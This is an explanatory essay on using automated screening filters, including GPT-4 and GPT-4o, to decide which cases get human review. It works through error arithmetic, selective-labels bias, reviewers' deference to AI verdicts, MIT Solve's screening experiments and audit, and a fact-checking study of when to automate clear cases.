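# Automated Screening as a Filter for Human Attention, and What Happens to the Cases It Rejects

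## What a screening filter does, and the errors it can make

Hospitals, employers, journals, courts and public agencies often receive more cases than their staff have time to examine. Many now use screening filters, software that sorts or scores cases first and so determines which ones get human time. A filter can be as simple as a keyword rule or as elaborate as a language model that processes whole applications. Organisations adopt filters so that people can spend their time where judgment matters most. The risk is that nobody looks critically at the cases a filter rejects, or that people accept the ones it approves without careful checking.

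The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971) that information uses up its readers' attention, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". One of his examples, which Caulfield reproduces in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (2018), was a foreign office whose teletypes fell behind whenever there was a lot of news. The ministry bought much faster printers, apparently without anyone asking whether the officials, including the minister, could read everything they printed.

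Simon drew a design rule from such cases, which *Information and Attention* quotes at length. He held that an information system saves attention only if it takes in more than it puts out, so its designer should first ask how much information it can keep away from everyone else. By that standard, a filter's purpose is to withhold cases from people. Karl Deutsch, a political scientist on the same panel, was warier. In Caulfield's summary, he wanted some redundancy in organisations so that no single bottleneck could lose something relevant. The argument has returned now that machine output is cheap. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the human capacity to verify results as the resource now in short supply.

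### A thousand cases and time for two hundred

Suppose an organisation receives 1,000 cases, of which 100 are good, such as strong applicants or sound research proposals. These are the target cases, which the screening is meant to find. Their share before any screening, here 10%, is the base rate. The staff have time for 200 careful reviews, in which a person has enough time and information to reach an independent judgment. A careful reviewer recognises 90% of good cases and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. The 90% is the reviewer's sensitivity, or recall, which is the share of target cases that a person or filter finds. A false rejection turns away a case that deserved to go forward, and a false acceptance lets through a case that should have been stopped.

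Without software, the staff could draw 200 cases at random and read those properly. The sample would contain about 20 good cases, and the staff would recognise 18 of them. Or they could skim all 1,000, giving each a fifth of the time. If they recognise 60% of good cases when skimming and accept 20% of bad ones, they would accept 60 good cases and 180 bad ones.

A filter gives each case a score. Cases that score above a threshold go to careful review, and the rest go into the rejected pile. Suppose 200 of 1,000 cases score above the threshold, 80 of them good and 120 bad. The reviewers accept 72 of the good cases and 12 of the bad ones. The 800 cases in the rejected pile include 20 good ones that nobody reads.

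| Arrangement | Good cases found | Good cases missed | Bad cases accepted | Good share of accepted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review of a random 200 | 18 | 82 | 18 | 50% |
| Skimming all 1,000 | 60 | 40 | 180 | 25% |
| Filter, then careful review of 200 | 72 | 28 | 12 | 86% |

The realistic alternative to the filter is usually skimming or some form of arbitrary neglect, as when a journal turns a paper away because no referee is free. A careful reading of everything would find 90 good cases, but it would take 1,000 reviews, five times what the staff can do. The filter leaves 20 good cases unread, compared with 80 under random selection.

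Even so, a filter can find fewer good cases than skimming does. If a fraction *s* of the good cases clears the threshold, careful reviewers find 90 × *s* of them, against 60 for skimming, so the filter finds more only if its sensitivity exceeds two thirds. This break-even point is the skimmer's sensitivity divided by the careful reviewer's. A less sensitive filter may still be worth using because it keeps out bad cases. With a sensitivity of 50%, it passes 50 good and 150 bad cases, and the reviewers accept 45 and 15 of them. Skimming accepts 15 more good cases but also 165 more bad ones, so it is better only if missing a good case is more than eleven times as harmful as accepting a bad one. Missing a cancer might be that harmful, but missing a mediocre grant proposal probably isn't.

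The base rate, meaning the share of all cases that are good, also affects how many accepted cases are good. If only 10 of the 1,000 cases are good, the same filter passes 8 good cases and 132 bad ones, and the same reviewers accept about 7 good and 13 bad. Most accepted cases are now bad, although the error rates have not changed.

*Epistemic Throughput* (You, 2026) derives a ceiling on what filtering can achieve in a setting much like this one, where a quick screen scores *K* cases and people can check only *B* of them. Random checking finds target cases at the base rate. Screening can add at most about 0.59 × √(*JK*/*B*) to that rate, where *J* measures, in bits, how much information the score gives about whether a case is worth checking. In the example, *K*/*B* is 5 and *J* is about 0.14 bits, so the ceiling is 59%. The filter's actual hit rate is 40%, since 80 of the 200 cases it passes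 are good. Even a weak score therefore helps if the pool is large, but the returns diminish. Making the pool four times as large at best doubles the gain, and the paper shows that where very high scores are rare, as on a bell curve, the gain grows only with the logarithm of the pool size.

The highest-scoring cases are also not always the best ones to review carefully. In *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation*, Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues (2026) studied programmes that have a fixed number of grants and can verify the need of only some applicants. They proved that officials should check applicants whose scores are near the point where the grants would run out if nobody were checked. Applicants well above that point get a grant without a check, and applicants well below it get neither, because checking them would seldom find anyone in need. Suppose there are 200 grants and 100 checks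 for 1,000 applicants, whose probabilities of need are spread evenly from 0 to 1. By the paper's formula, officials should check applicants with probabilities between about 0.78 and 0.88. This gets 193 grants to people in need, compared with 180 if officials use scores alone. The proof assumes that the probabilities are accurate and the checks are infallible. Even under those assumptions, the best design rejects about 783 applicants without a check and awards about 117 grants on the score alone.

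### How scrutiny gets lost

Some of that neglect is worth accepting. Crowding out of scrutiny is the loss of critical examination that the filter itself causes. It can happen when nobody opens a rejected case, when the reader of an open file follows the filter, or when the reader of an approved case checks it less carefully.

The most obvious error is a good case that nobody opens. In the example, a reviewer who worked through the rejected pile would find one good case in every 40, against two in every five among the cases that passed. A busy office will never read the rejected pile, and at those rates it is hard to say that it should. But a fixed filter rejects the same sort of case every time, however often it returns, whereas a random draw would give every case a one-in-five chance of being read each time it came in.

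A reviewer who opens a rejected file may still defer to the filter, which means following its verdict where their own unaided judgment would have differed. Suppose staff find time for 200 extra reviews and spend them on rejected cases, about 5 of which are good. Independent reviewers would accept four or five of the good cases. Reviewers who can see the word "reject", and who give way to it in half of their disagreements, would accept two. The organisation can report 400 careful reviews in either case. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) raises this worry about referees who receive machine suggestions. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people made both this mistake and the opposite one, trusting bad AI choices and failing to trust good ones.

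The pass mark can also lead reviewers to look less closely at a case, even when they still form their own judgment. If their rate of wrongful acceptance rises from 10% to 20%, they let in 24 bad cases instead of 12. That is far fewer than the 180 that skimming admits, but more than the 18 that reviewers of a random 200 would let in, even though those reviewers faced 60 more bad cases.

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) provides some experimental evidence for this effect. Students searched images of circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had apparently inspected the boards and marked the defects. The marks were right for three blocks of 80 images, but in the fourth block the robot missed five defects. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of the five on average, while those working alone found 4.2. The students working after the robot still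 uncovered nearly the whole surface of the boards, took their time and rated their effort as high. Cymek and colleagues suspect that they moved the mouse as before but paid less attention to what it uncovered. A log of working hours would not show such a drop in attention. The study had 42 participants and only five missed defects, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports two later experiments in which pairs of people inspected images one after the other, in a task modelled on reading mammograms. Second inspectors showed no sign of slacking when they could not see the first inspector's marks, but they searched for significantly less time when the marks were visible. Even then, they found about as many targets as the first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms, and the pairs still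 found more targets than people working alone. Putting less effort into a case that someone has already checked can therefore be sensible.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models how long a checker should spend on a draft by weighing checking time against the time lost later if an error is missed. Suppose an error that is present takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, and wastes 600 minutes if it gets out. The best checking time is then about 16 minutes for a draft from a source that errs 20% of the time, and about four minutes for one from a source that errs 2% of the time. In both cases 0.85% of drafts go out with an error, so the shorter check doesn't reduce quality. But a checker who wrongly assumes a 2% error rate when the true rate is 20% spends four minutes and lets 8.5% of drafts out with an error, ten times as many.

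Lijo also tried this on AI reviewers checking briefs with nine figures each. When the reviewer was told that the drafter made errors a tenth as often as it really did, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. A reviewer told the true rate let none through. This supports the model's logic, but it is weak evidence about human staff, who may respond differently to a stated error rate.

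Wrongful acceptances can rise even when reviewers are as careful as before. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) reports that stricter settings on face recognition software left fewer false matches, but human reviewers had more trouble spotting those that remained. This makes sense, since the bad cases that get through a good filter tend to be the ones that most resemble good cases. The 10% error rate in the example, which is for people reviewing unfiltered cases, may therefore be too low once a filter has removed the easy ones.

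### Two approvals, or either one

A filter followed by a reviewer is a chain of two fallible judges. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986), an economics paper, compares two ways of arranging judges who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, the judges work in series, and a project goes ahead only if both approve it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, as in a market where a project rejected by one firm can be taken to another.

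If two judges each independently approve a project with probability *p*, a series arrangement, which requires both approvals, accepts it with probability *p*². A parallel arrangement, which requires only one, accepts it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². If each judge approves good projects with probability 0.8 and bad ones with probability 0.3, the series arrangement accepts 64% of good projects and 9% of bad ones, while the parallel arrangement accepts 96% and 51%. From a pool of 100 good and 900 bad projects, the series arrangement would accept 64 good and 81 bad on average, and the parallel arrangement 96 good and 459 bad.

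Letting either judge approve a project and requiring both to approve it give different results only when the judges disagree. In this pile, they disagree on 32 good projects and 378 bad ones, so letting either judge approve makes more money only if a good project brings in nearly twelve times what a bad one loses. If good and bad projects were equally common, a ratio of about 1.3 would be enough.

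In the running example, the filter and the reviewer work in series, so a case must pass both. The filter passes 80% of good cases and the reviewer recognises 90% of those, so 72% get through. The two could instead work in parallel, with the organisation accepting whatever the filter passes and sending the rest to people. This would accept 98 good cases and 198 bad ones, but it would require 800 careful reviews. An organisation with time for only 200 cannot do that, which is why filters so often come first in a series, with the false rejections that a series brings.

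These formulas assume that the judges err independently. Cymek gives the textbook calculation, in which two inspectors who each catch 70% of faults together catch 91%, but notes that people who know about each other's work rarely err independently. In the extreme case, the reviewer always copies the filter, and the second approval adds no information.

Judges also adjust their strictness to their position in the system. In the discussion-paper version of the argument, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) let each judge choose how strict to be. Judges in a series set a lower bar than judges in parallel, because each knows that another check comes before or after. Here the lowered guard is a rational response to the arrangement. With fixed judges, a poorer pool of projects favours the series, but once judges adapt, Sah and Stiglitz find the reverse in a worked case with equal gains and losses, where the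 parallel system earns more when fewer than half of the projects are good. Fixed approval rates are therefore an unreliable basis for predicting what happens after an organisation installs a filter.

Berger and colleagues tested a compromise in which a person and a machine judge each case independently, and a second person decides when they disagree. Across six datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection, this was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. The benefit shrinks as the errors of people and machine become more similar. The scheme protects independence well, but at least one person must still judge every case, so it can't help an office that can read only a fifth of its post.

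### Selective labels

The number of good cases a filter rejects cannot be determined from ordinary records, because outcomes exist only for cases that went forward. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in their 2017 paper *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases the defendant.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes advising a small-loans company that wanted to compare an AI system with its loan officers. When the officers had approved a loan that the system would have refused, the company could use repayment data to check who was right. It couldn't do this when the officers had refused a loan that the system would have approved, because there was no loan to repay. Wrongly approving a loan loses the lender money, while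 wrongly refusing one harms the applicant, and the lender never learns of the mistake.

In the running example, the organisation sees that 80 of the 200 cases it reviewed were good, which is four times the 10% base rate it assumes. Suppose the original 1,000 cases actually contained 200 good ones instead of 100. If the filter still passes 80 good and 120 bad cases, and the reviewers still accept 72 of the good ones and 12 of the bad ones, every number the organisation can see is unchanged. But the filter's sensitivity is 40% instead of 80%, the rejected pile holds 120 good cases instead of 20, and skimming would have found 120 good cases, compared with 72 using the filter. With only the passed cases, the organisation can conclude only that the sensitivity is between 9% and 100%. To narrow that range, it has to review some rejected cases, ideally a random audit sample.

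Comparing several filters doesn't solve this problem. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compares nine sets of screening decisions, by people and by language models, on the same research literature. Of 316 eligible records, seven were kept in only one of the nine sets, each time by a human workflow. But a record could count as eligible only if at least one of four workflows had advanced it, so the number of eligible records that all four rejected is unknown.

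A randomised trial can recover part of the missing information. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which chance decides whether the human decision-maker gets the AI's advice. Researchers can then measure the difference in accuracy between people with and without advice, even though many outcomes stay hidden. The same data give only a range for the accuracy of the AI acting alone.

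The problem gets worse when developers also train the filter on cases that went forward. Medical researchers have long known a version of this as verification bias, which arises because doctors confirm a diagnosis only in the patients they choose to test. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and predict which patients would need a stent or bypass. The training data came from patients whose doctors had ordered cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test of the arteries. Among such patients the models scored 0.740 to 0.770, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Among patients who had neither that test nor a stress test, they scored 0.381 to 0.478 at predicting serious cardiac events within 30 days. Those scores are worse than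 chance, meaning the models tended to rank patients who went on to have an event below those who did not.

This happens because doctors test some patients for their symptoms and others for an alarming ECG. Suppose 5% of patients have a form of heart disease that leaves no trace on the ECG. Among patients with a normal ECG, doctors test 90% of those who have the disease, because of their symptoms, and 10% of everyone else. Then 32% of the tested patients with a normal ECG have the disease, compared with 0.6% of the untested ones. When the ECG looks alarming, doctors test nearly everyone, so only about 5% of the tested patients have the disease. A model trained only on tested patients therefore learns to treat a normal ECG as a warning sign for this disease, and if the effect is strong enough, it reverses the model's whole ranking.

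The two scores measure different things, since a cardiac event is an imperfect stand-in for a missed diagnosis, but this cannot explain the whole drop. Models that Schubert and colleagues trained on forms of the disease that do show on an ECG still scored 0.680 to 0.709. A hospital that evaluated the original three models only on its catheterised patients would have seen nothing wrong with them.

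## An innovation contest: screeners who saw an AI's pass or fail

Researchers can avoid the selective labels problem by having people judge the same cases, including those a filter rejects, with and without seeing its verdict. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, did this in 2024 at MIT Solve, which runs yearly contests for technology projects with a social purpose. Solve had more than 2,200 applicants that year. Its staff normally reject about half of applicants in a first screening, and outside judges score the rest. Two screeners read each application separately and confer only if they disagree. As the number of applications grew, the staff could no longer keep up.

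Screeners go through five criteria in order and reject an application as soon as it fails one. Three criteria, which Lane and colleagues call objective, are matters of fact, at least in principle: whether the project has reached the prototype stage, addresses the contest's question and depends on technology. The two subjective criteria are whether the application is complete and understandable, and whether it is good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

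### The experiment

The team drew 48 submissions at random from the 531 entries to a contest on health equity and ran them through GPT-4, a leading language model at the time. GPT-4 checked each submission against each criterion separately, using one passing and one failing example from the previous year as a guide. It wrote out its reasons, then gave a probability that the submission met the criterion. To pass, a submission needed a probability of at least 75% on every criterion. The team chose that threshold, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary, because Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the entries. GPT-4 passed 20 submissions and failed 11 on objective criteria and 17 on subjective ones.

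The screeners were 72 experts and 156 community members. People counted as experts if they were connected with Solve, as staff (20) or as reviewers or affiliates (52). The community members were business undergraduates and members of an international leadership programme. Each person worked in two of three conditions: no AI verdict, GPT-4's pass or fail on each criterion, or the same verdicts with GPT-4's written reasons. Everyone had the full application and could open an AI-written summary of it, so even the control condition included some help from AI. An on-screen timer counted down from 2.5 minutes for each submission. The experiment produced 3,002 decisions, with about 20 screeners per submission in each condition.

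| GPT-4's verdict | Submissions | Passed by screeners who saw no verdict | Passed by those who saw the verdict only | Passed by those who saw verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 20 | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on objective criteria | 11 | 41% | 18% | 21% |
| Fail on subjective criteria | 17 | 76% | 56% | 44% |
| All submissions | 48 | 68% | 62% | 57% |

The overall pass rates understate GPT-4's influence because its verdicts raised approvals in some cases and lowered them in others. When it advised passing, approvals rose by 10 percentage points, whether or not the verdict came with reasons. When it advised failing on objective criteria, approvals fell by 23 points with the verdict alone and by 20 with reasons, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On subjective criteria, they fell by 20 points with the verdict alone and by 32 with reasons, a difference unlikely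 to be due to chance.

So the written reasons added to the verdict's influence only when GPT-4 advised rejection on a matter of opinion. This makes some sense, because a screener can check the application to see whether a project has a prototype, and a paragraph of argument adds little to that. A screener can't look up whether a project deserves a reviewer's time, so a fluent case against it may be enough to persuade the screener. The contrast comes from only 17 submissions. Many screeners read each one, so the results for those 17 are fairly reliable, but GPT-4 might have written more or less persuasive reasons about another 17.

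The rate of deference counts only disagreements, so these changes do not measure it directly. Unaided screeners rejected 22% of the submissions that GPT-4 passed. Approvals of those submissions rose by 10 points, so screeners deferred to GPT-4 in at least 47% of the disagreements. By the same calculation, they deferred in at least 56% of disagreements over objective fails when they saw the verdict alone, and in at least 48% when they also saw reasons. For subjective fails, the figures are 27% and 42%. Screeners therefore deferred least when they saw only the verdict on a subjective fail, and adding reasons brought deference most of the way to its level in the other cases.

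Solve's usual safeguard of having two people read each submission separately would also get weaker. Unaided screeners rejected the subjectively failed submissions 24% of the time, so two of them would both reject one about 6% of the time, and the rest would get at least one vote in their favour. If both readers saw the verdict and the reasons, they would both reject a submission about 31% of the time. These figures are rough because they assume that all 17 submissions are equally likely to fail and that the two readers are otherwise independent.

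Lane and colleagues found similar effects among experts and community screeners, with one exception. Where GPT-4 advised passing and gave reasons, approvals rose by 16 points among community screeners and by only 3 among experts. Expertise may have mattered elsewhere too, because the main test compares overall pass rates, where extra deference to passes and extra deference to fails cancel out. When the results are split by verdict, community screeners moved further towards GPT-4 than experts did in all six comparisons, although only the gap on passes with reasons was statistically clear. On subjective fails with the verdict alone, for instance, approvals fell by 12 points among experts and 23 among community screeners. Experts did still defer to GPT-4. When it gave reasons, their approvals of those submissions fell by 27 points.

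### Time, clicks and attention

The team had listed time efficiency among its outcomes in the AEA RCT Registry, where researchers record their plans in advance, but the AI's help saved no measurable time. The estimated differences between conditions were two seconds or less, with a margin of error of about eight seconds. The timer may explain this, since it pushed everyone towards the same pace. With the timer running, any time spent on GPT-4's reasons probably left less time for the application. The reasons ran to around 200 words per criterion, which take most of a minute to read.

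Eye tracking shows this kind of displacement more directly. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations drew people's gaze away from the shift plan they were supposed to judge, apparently replacing their own checking. But they did not accept significantly more of the AI's advice, and three participants never noticed the explanations. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), a large behavioural experiment, is closer to the Solve result. Explanations written by a language model somewhat increased people's reliance on AI predictions, but accuracy was much the same as with the predictions alone, however persuasive the text.

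The Solve experiment logged mouse clicks for everyone except the 20 staff members. When GPT-4 had failed a submission on objective criteria, more clicks went with more rejections in all three conditions, though the link was only a little over a quarter as strong among screeners who saw reasons as among those who saw no verdict. Lane and colleagues conclude that screeners who engaged more deeply overrode these verdicts more often, especially if they had seen reasons, but their regression supports a weaker claim. The experiment also didn't assign people to click more or less, so doubt may cause the clicks, because a screener who already doubts a verdict may look for evidence against it.

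On subjective fails, the tendency of heavy clickers to reject was strongest among screeners who saw only the verdict. Lane and colleagues suggest that these screeners were looking for the reason for an unexplained rejection, while those given written reasons felt less need to look. That would fit the pass rates, though clicks are a crude measure of what screeners were reading.

The reasons also may not show how GPT-4 reached its verdicts, even when they are plausible. GPT-4 wrote them before the score, so they could have influenced it. But a member of the research team explains in ESSEC Knowledge's podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox* that the team calls them narratives because the AI is offering a rationale rather than explaining itself.

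### Were the extra rejections mistakes?

Deferring to the AI is harmful only if its verdicts are worse than the judgments they replace. GPT-4 was instructed to pass only submissions that clearly met the criterion, and it passed 42% of them, against 68% for unaided screeners. In interviews, screeners said they tended to give applicants the benefit of the doubt when they saw no clear reason to reject. Solve can't advance two thirds of its applicants, so it wanted some of the extra rejections.

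Nobody knows which of the 48 projects would improve anyone's health, so the screeners' choices can only be checked against other people's opinions. Solve judges separately rated all 48 submissions, with each judge rating six chosen at random. The submissions that unaided screeners passed scored 0.15 points higher for innovativeness than the ones they rejected. The gap grew to 0.37 points when screeners saw only GPT-4's verdict, and to 0.31 when they also saw its reasons. It also widened on feasibility, likely impact and fit with the contest. On average, GPT-4 steered screeners towards submissions that the judges preferred, and these ratings show no sign that it steered them away from novel ones.

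Later versions of the paper are less favourable to the written reasons. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) reports that both AI groups outperformed unaided screeners, but that reasons increased compliance without improving quality and may have led people to reject more unconventional projects with high potential. According to Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), the 2026 version used an independent expert panel as the benchmark, and only verdicts without reasons improved decisions. Judged against the panel, reasons substantially increased false rejections. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's blog post, says that the panel had four members and that reasons reduced false acceptances.

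If that is right, the reasons made screeners stricter, and whether this did harm depends on the consequences of each kind of error. At a first screening, a false acceptance takes up some of an outside judge's reading time, while a false rejection ends the application, so Solve should worry more about false rejections. But the benchmark is weak, because experts disagree about early-stage projects and the standing of the reasons group changed between versions of the paper even though the experiment was the same.

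GPT-4 is also an old model now. Tech Times' *AI Predicts Startup Success Better Than Expert Panels* (2026) describes a working paper by Felipe Csaszar and others that had a measurable outcome, the money that 30 new ventures raised on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly predicted which of two ventures would raise more nearly four times in five, and the best human forecasters did so about three times in five. Combining human forecasts with the AI's gave less accurate predictions than using the AI's alone. Reviewers make better decisions if they defer to a filter that good. However, the money raised on Kickstarter is a poor measure of what a health project is worth.

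The screeners suggested forming their own opinion before seeing the AI's. That would protect their independence, but Lane and colleagues point out that it could also take more time and effort per application.

### Pass, fail or to review

In 2025 Solve went further and let software decide some applications. The tool, which Solve built with researchers from Harvard Business School and the University of Washington, estimated each application's probability of passing and marked it "pass", "fail" or "to review". MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* explains that staff decided only the applications marked "to review". In effect the tool had two thresholds and people handled the uncertain cases between them, which is broadly where human review should go according to Cortes-Gomez and colleagues' proof. But there was no longer a screener who could overrule the tool when it marked an application "fail".

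Solve received more than 2,900 applications that year. MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* estimates that reviewing them all by hand would have taken over 190 hours. That is about four minutes per application, so the human work that the tool replaced was closer to skimming than to careful review. The paper also reports that the tool halved screening time while maintaining the quality of evaluation. That saved about 95 hours, or two to three weeks of one person's time.

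Staff rejected most of the applications in the middle bin, from 59% in the economic prosperity contest to 73% in health. Only 3% of the bin reached the semifinals, and under 1% became finalists or winners. MIT Solve sees this as a sign that it could adjust the thresholds and have people review fewer applications. That may well be sensible, but the low success rate is hard to interpret without the rate for automatic passes, which Solve does not give. If half of all applications went to review, as the halved screening time suggests, about 44 of them reached the semifinals. Stricter thresholds would reject some of those unread, though perhaps only a few if the weakest applications have the lowest scores.

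There is some evidence that they do. On average, the middle-bin applications that staff advanced had higher passing probabilities than those they rejected. Among automatic passes, applications with higher probabilities tended to get better scores from later reviewers. The agreement with staff is good evidence only if staff could not see the probabilities. If they could, the 2024 experiment suggests that some of the agreement was deference to the AI.

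The tool's reasons were less reliable than its verdicts. In 53% of the cases where staff and software both failed an application, staff thought at least one of the tool's stated reasons was wrong. The most common mistakes were about fit with the contest and use of technology, two criteria that the experiment had classed as objective. Staff considered 63% of the longer written rationales clear and accurate enough to send to applicants, but Solve has not yet felt confident enough to send them. Lane and colleagues had proposed that software screen out applications on objective criteria before people see the rest. These mistakes are a reason to be cautious about that proposal. Another is that unaided screeners in the experiment passed 41% of GPT-4's fails on objective criteria.

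### An audit of 80 decisions

Solve also had people check 80 of the automatic decisions, and they agreed with 70. Eight of the ten disputed decisions were passes, which Solve calls the safer kind of error because later judges can still reject those applications. The other two were fails. When reviewers looked again, they decided that one had deserved to fail and the other had been wrongly rejected, although they did not think it would have reached the semifinals.

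The audit found one false rejection, but Solve does not say how many of the 80 audited cases were fails, so the error rate among fails is unknown. If 40 were fails, the observed rate was 2.5%, and the upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval is about 13%. At a true rate of 13%, a random sample of 40 fails would still contain no more than one error about one time in 40. The upper end would be 25% if the audit included only 20 fails, and 9% if it included 60.

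Suppose the tool failed a quarter of the 2,900 applications, or 725. At an error rate of 2.5%, it would have wrongly rejected about 18 of them, and at 13%, about 95. These applications met Solve's screening criteria, though most would not have won anything. Litigators have standard methods for choosing the size of such samples, but Solve clearly has time for a larger one. Checking another 300 failed applications at four minutes each would take 20 hours, about a fifth of the time the tool saved.

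The calculation also assumes that Solve chose the 80 at random and that the auditors did not know what the tool had decided, but Solve's account doesn't establish either. In the 2024 experiment, screeners agreed with 38% of GPT-4's fails when they could not see its verdict and 60% when they could, so auditors who see a fail verdict may confirm false rejections that a reader who had not seen it would have caught. If only the disputed fails were reviewed again, that would also have biased the result in the tool's favor, because a second review could show that an apparent error was not one but could not find errors among the fails that everybody had agreed on.

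## A fact-checking experiment: which cases to leave to the machine

A tool like MIT Solve's, which decides the clear applications and leaves the middle to staff, needs two thresholds. The right thresholds depend on how well people would judge the cases on either side. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found a way to measure this and tested it on 3,501 people who checked facts with an AI's help. The August 2026 version adds estimates for a much newer AI model.

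### What the designer has to measure

Each case in the setup is either true or false, and an AI gives a probability *x* that it is true. The probabilities must be calibrated, meaning that 70% of the cases with a score of 0.7 are true. A designer can let the AI decide a case or give it to a person, and if a person decides, the designer also chooses how much of the score they see. An AI that decides alone picks the likelier answer, so it is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger, which is 80% for a score of either 0.8 or 0.2.

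The designer then needs to know how often a person is right after seeing a score of *x*. Agarwal and colleagues call this *V*(*x*) and estimate it by showing people the scores for many cases with known answers and recording the share they get right at each score. The paper calls *V* a sufficient statistic because it already includes the effects of people's knowledge, biases and laziness, so the designer doesn't have to know why they make mistakes.

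Knowing *V*, the designer can predict how a policy will perform before trying it. Suppose people see only a traffic light that sorts the scores into low, middle and high. In the experiment, the average scores in these groups were 0.24, 0.57 and 0.81, and *V* at those points was 73%, 64% and 79%. The averages imply that roughly 13%, 33% and 53% of cases fell into the three groups, so people should get about 73% right overall. If the AI instead decides the cases in the low and high groups, accuracy in those groups rises to 76% and 81%, and overall accuracy rises to about 75%.

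The shape of *V* determines how much of the AI's score people should see. If *V* curves upwards like a bowl, showing the exact score is best, because people are less accurate when shown the average of two scores than they are on average when shown each score. If people stop making an effort when the AI is confident, *V* can dip at the ends, and hiding some of the scores may be better. Automation helps only where people use the score badly, because someone who used it perfectly could always copy the AI and so would never do worse than it.

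All this assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they receive, whatever its wording or origin. They must do equally well when told "0.7" and when told "either 0.5 or 0.9, with equal chances". This can fail if people and the AI have the same information. In the extreme case, a person who knows exactly what the AI knows would always be right after hearing "either 0 or 1, with equal chances", because they could tell which it was, but would be right only half the time after hearing "0.5".

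### The experiment

In July 2024, 1,501 American adults on Prolific, a site that recruits paid study participants, each judged 30 statements while seeing GPT-4o's score. The statements came from FEVEROUS, a database of claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia and other annotators labelled true or false. About 65% were true. GPT-4o had no internet access, but the participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance at $20 that grew with their accuracy, and they learned the right answer after each statement.

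The team used these results to estimate *V* and choose five policies. It registered the policies that August in an amendment to its plan, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024). In September, 2,000 new participants each judged eight statements under every policy, in random order.

| Policy | Accuracy expected from July | Accuracy in September | Human seconds per statement |
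|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, no scores | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 |
| People decide everything, traffic light | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 |
| People decide everything, exact scores | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 |
| AI decides clear cases, people see no scores for the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 |
| AI decides clear cases, people see exact scores for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 |

The times in the last two rows count automated statements as taking no time. GPT-4o alone would have been right on 73.3% of statements, so the best policy beat both the AI and people who had its scores, with less than half the human time. That policy automated statements with scores below 0.33 or above 0.69.

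Showing people the scores for the remaining statements added only 0.2 percentage points to accuracy, a difference that could easily be chance. Accuracy hardly varies with the score in that middle range, because a person learns little from a score of 0.45 or 0.6. When people decided everything, the scores added 3.5 points. An organisation that automates its clear cases can therefore hide the scores of the others with almost no loss of accuracy, and people cannot defer to scores they don't see.

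All five predictions were within 1.6 points of the September results. *V* also did well on a more demanding test, predicting the accuracy of particular groups. It predicted 73% and 79% for the low and high traffic-light groups, and the participants reached 73% and 78%. An older method, which assumes that people's accuracy stays the same whatever they see, would have predicted 61% and 74%. The clearest miss was for people who saw no scores, who did better than expected. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because statements that are clear-cut for the AI also tend to be easier for people, which slightly violates their assumption.

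### Overconfidence and lost effort

In the Solve contest, screeners gave way to GPT-4 in around half of their disagreements with it, and the worry was that they deferred too much, whereas the fact-checkers deferred too little. They were right 62% of the time when the AI's score was 0.5, which made its answer no better than a guess, but when the AI was confident they would have done better to copy its answer.

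They may have distrusted the AI or overrated their own knowledge. Their answers suggest the latter, since 29% of the statements they marked as certainly false were true, and 16% of those they marked as certainly true were false. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 for correcting distrust of the AI. The team did not plan this analysis in advance, and it assumes that everyone combines the two kinds of information in the same way.

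Professionals may have the opposite problem. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. An earlier analysis estimated that the radiologists gave the AI a weight of 0.26 and themselves 0.87, where 1 is the right weight for an independent source. The fact-checkers gave the AI about 0.8 and themselves about 1.6. So a remedy that works for amateurs, such as showing them how often they are wrong, may do little for specialists.

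Agarwal and colleagues calculate that exaggerating the scores to correct for stubborn reviewers would raise expected accuracy from 73.5% to 74.7% if reviewers took the scores at face value. Once reviewers learned to discount them, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly worse than with unexaggerated scores.

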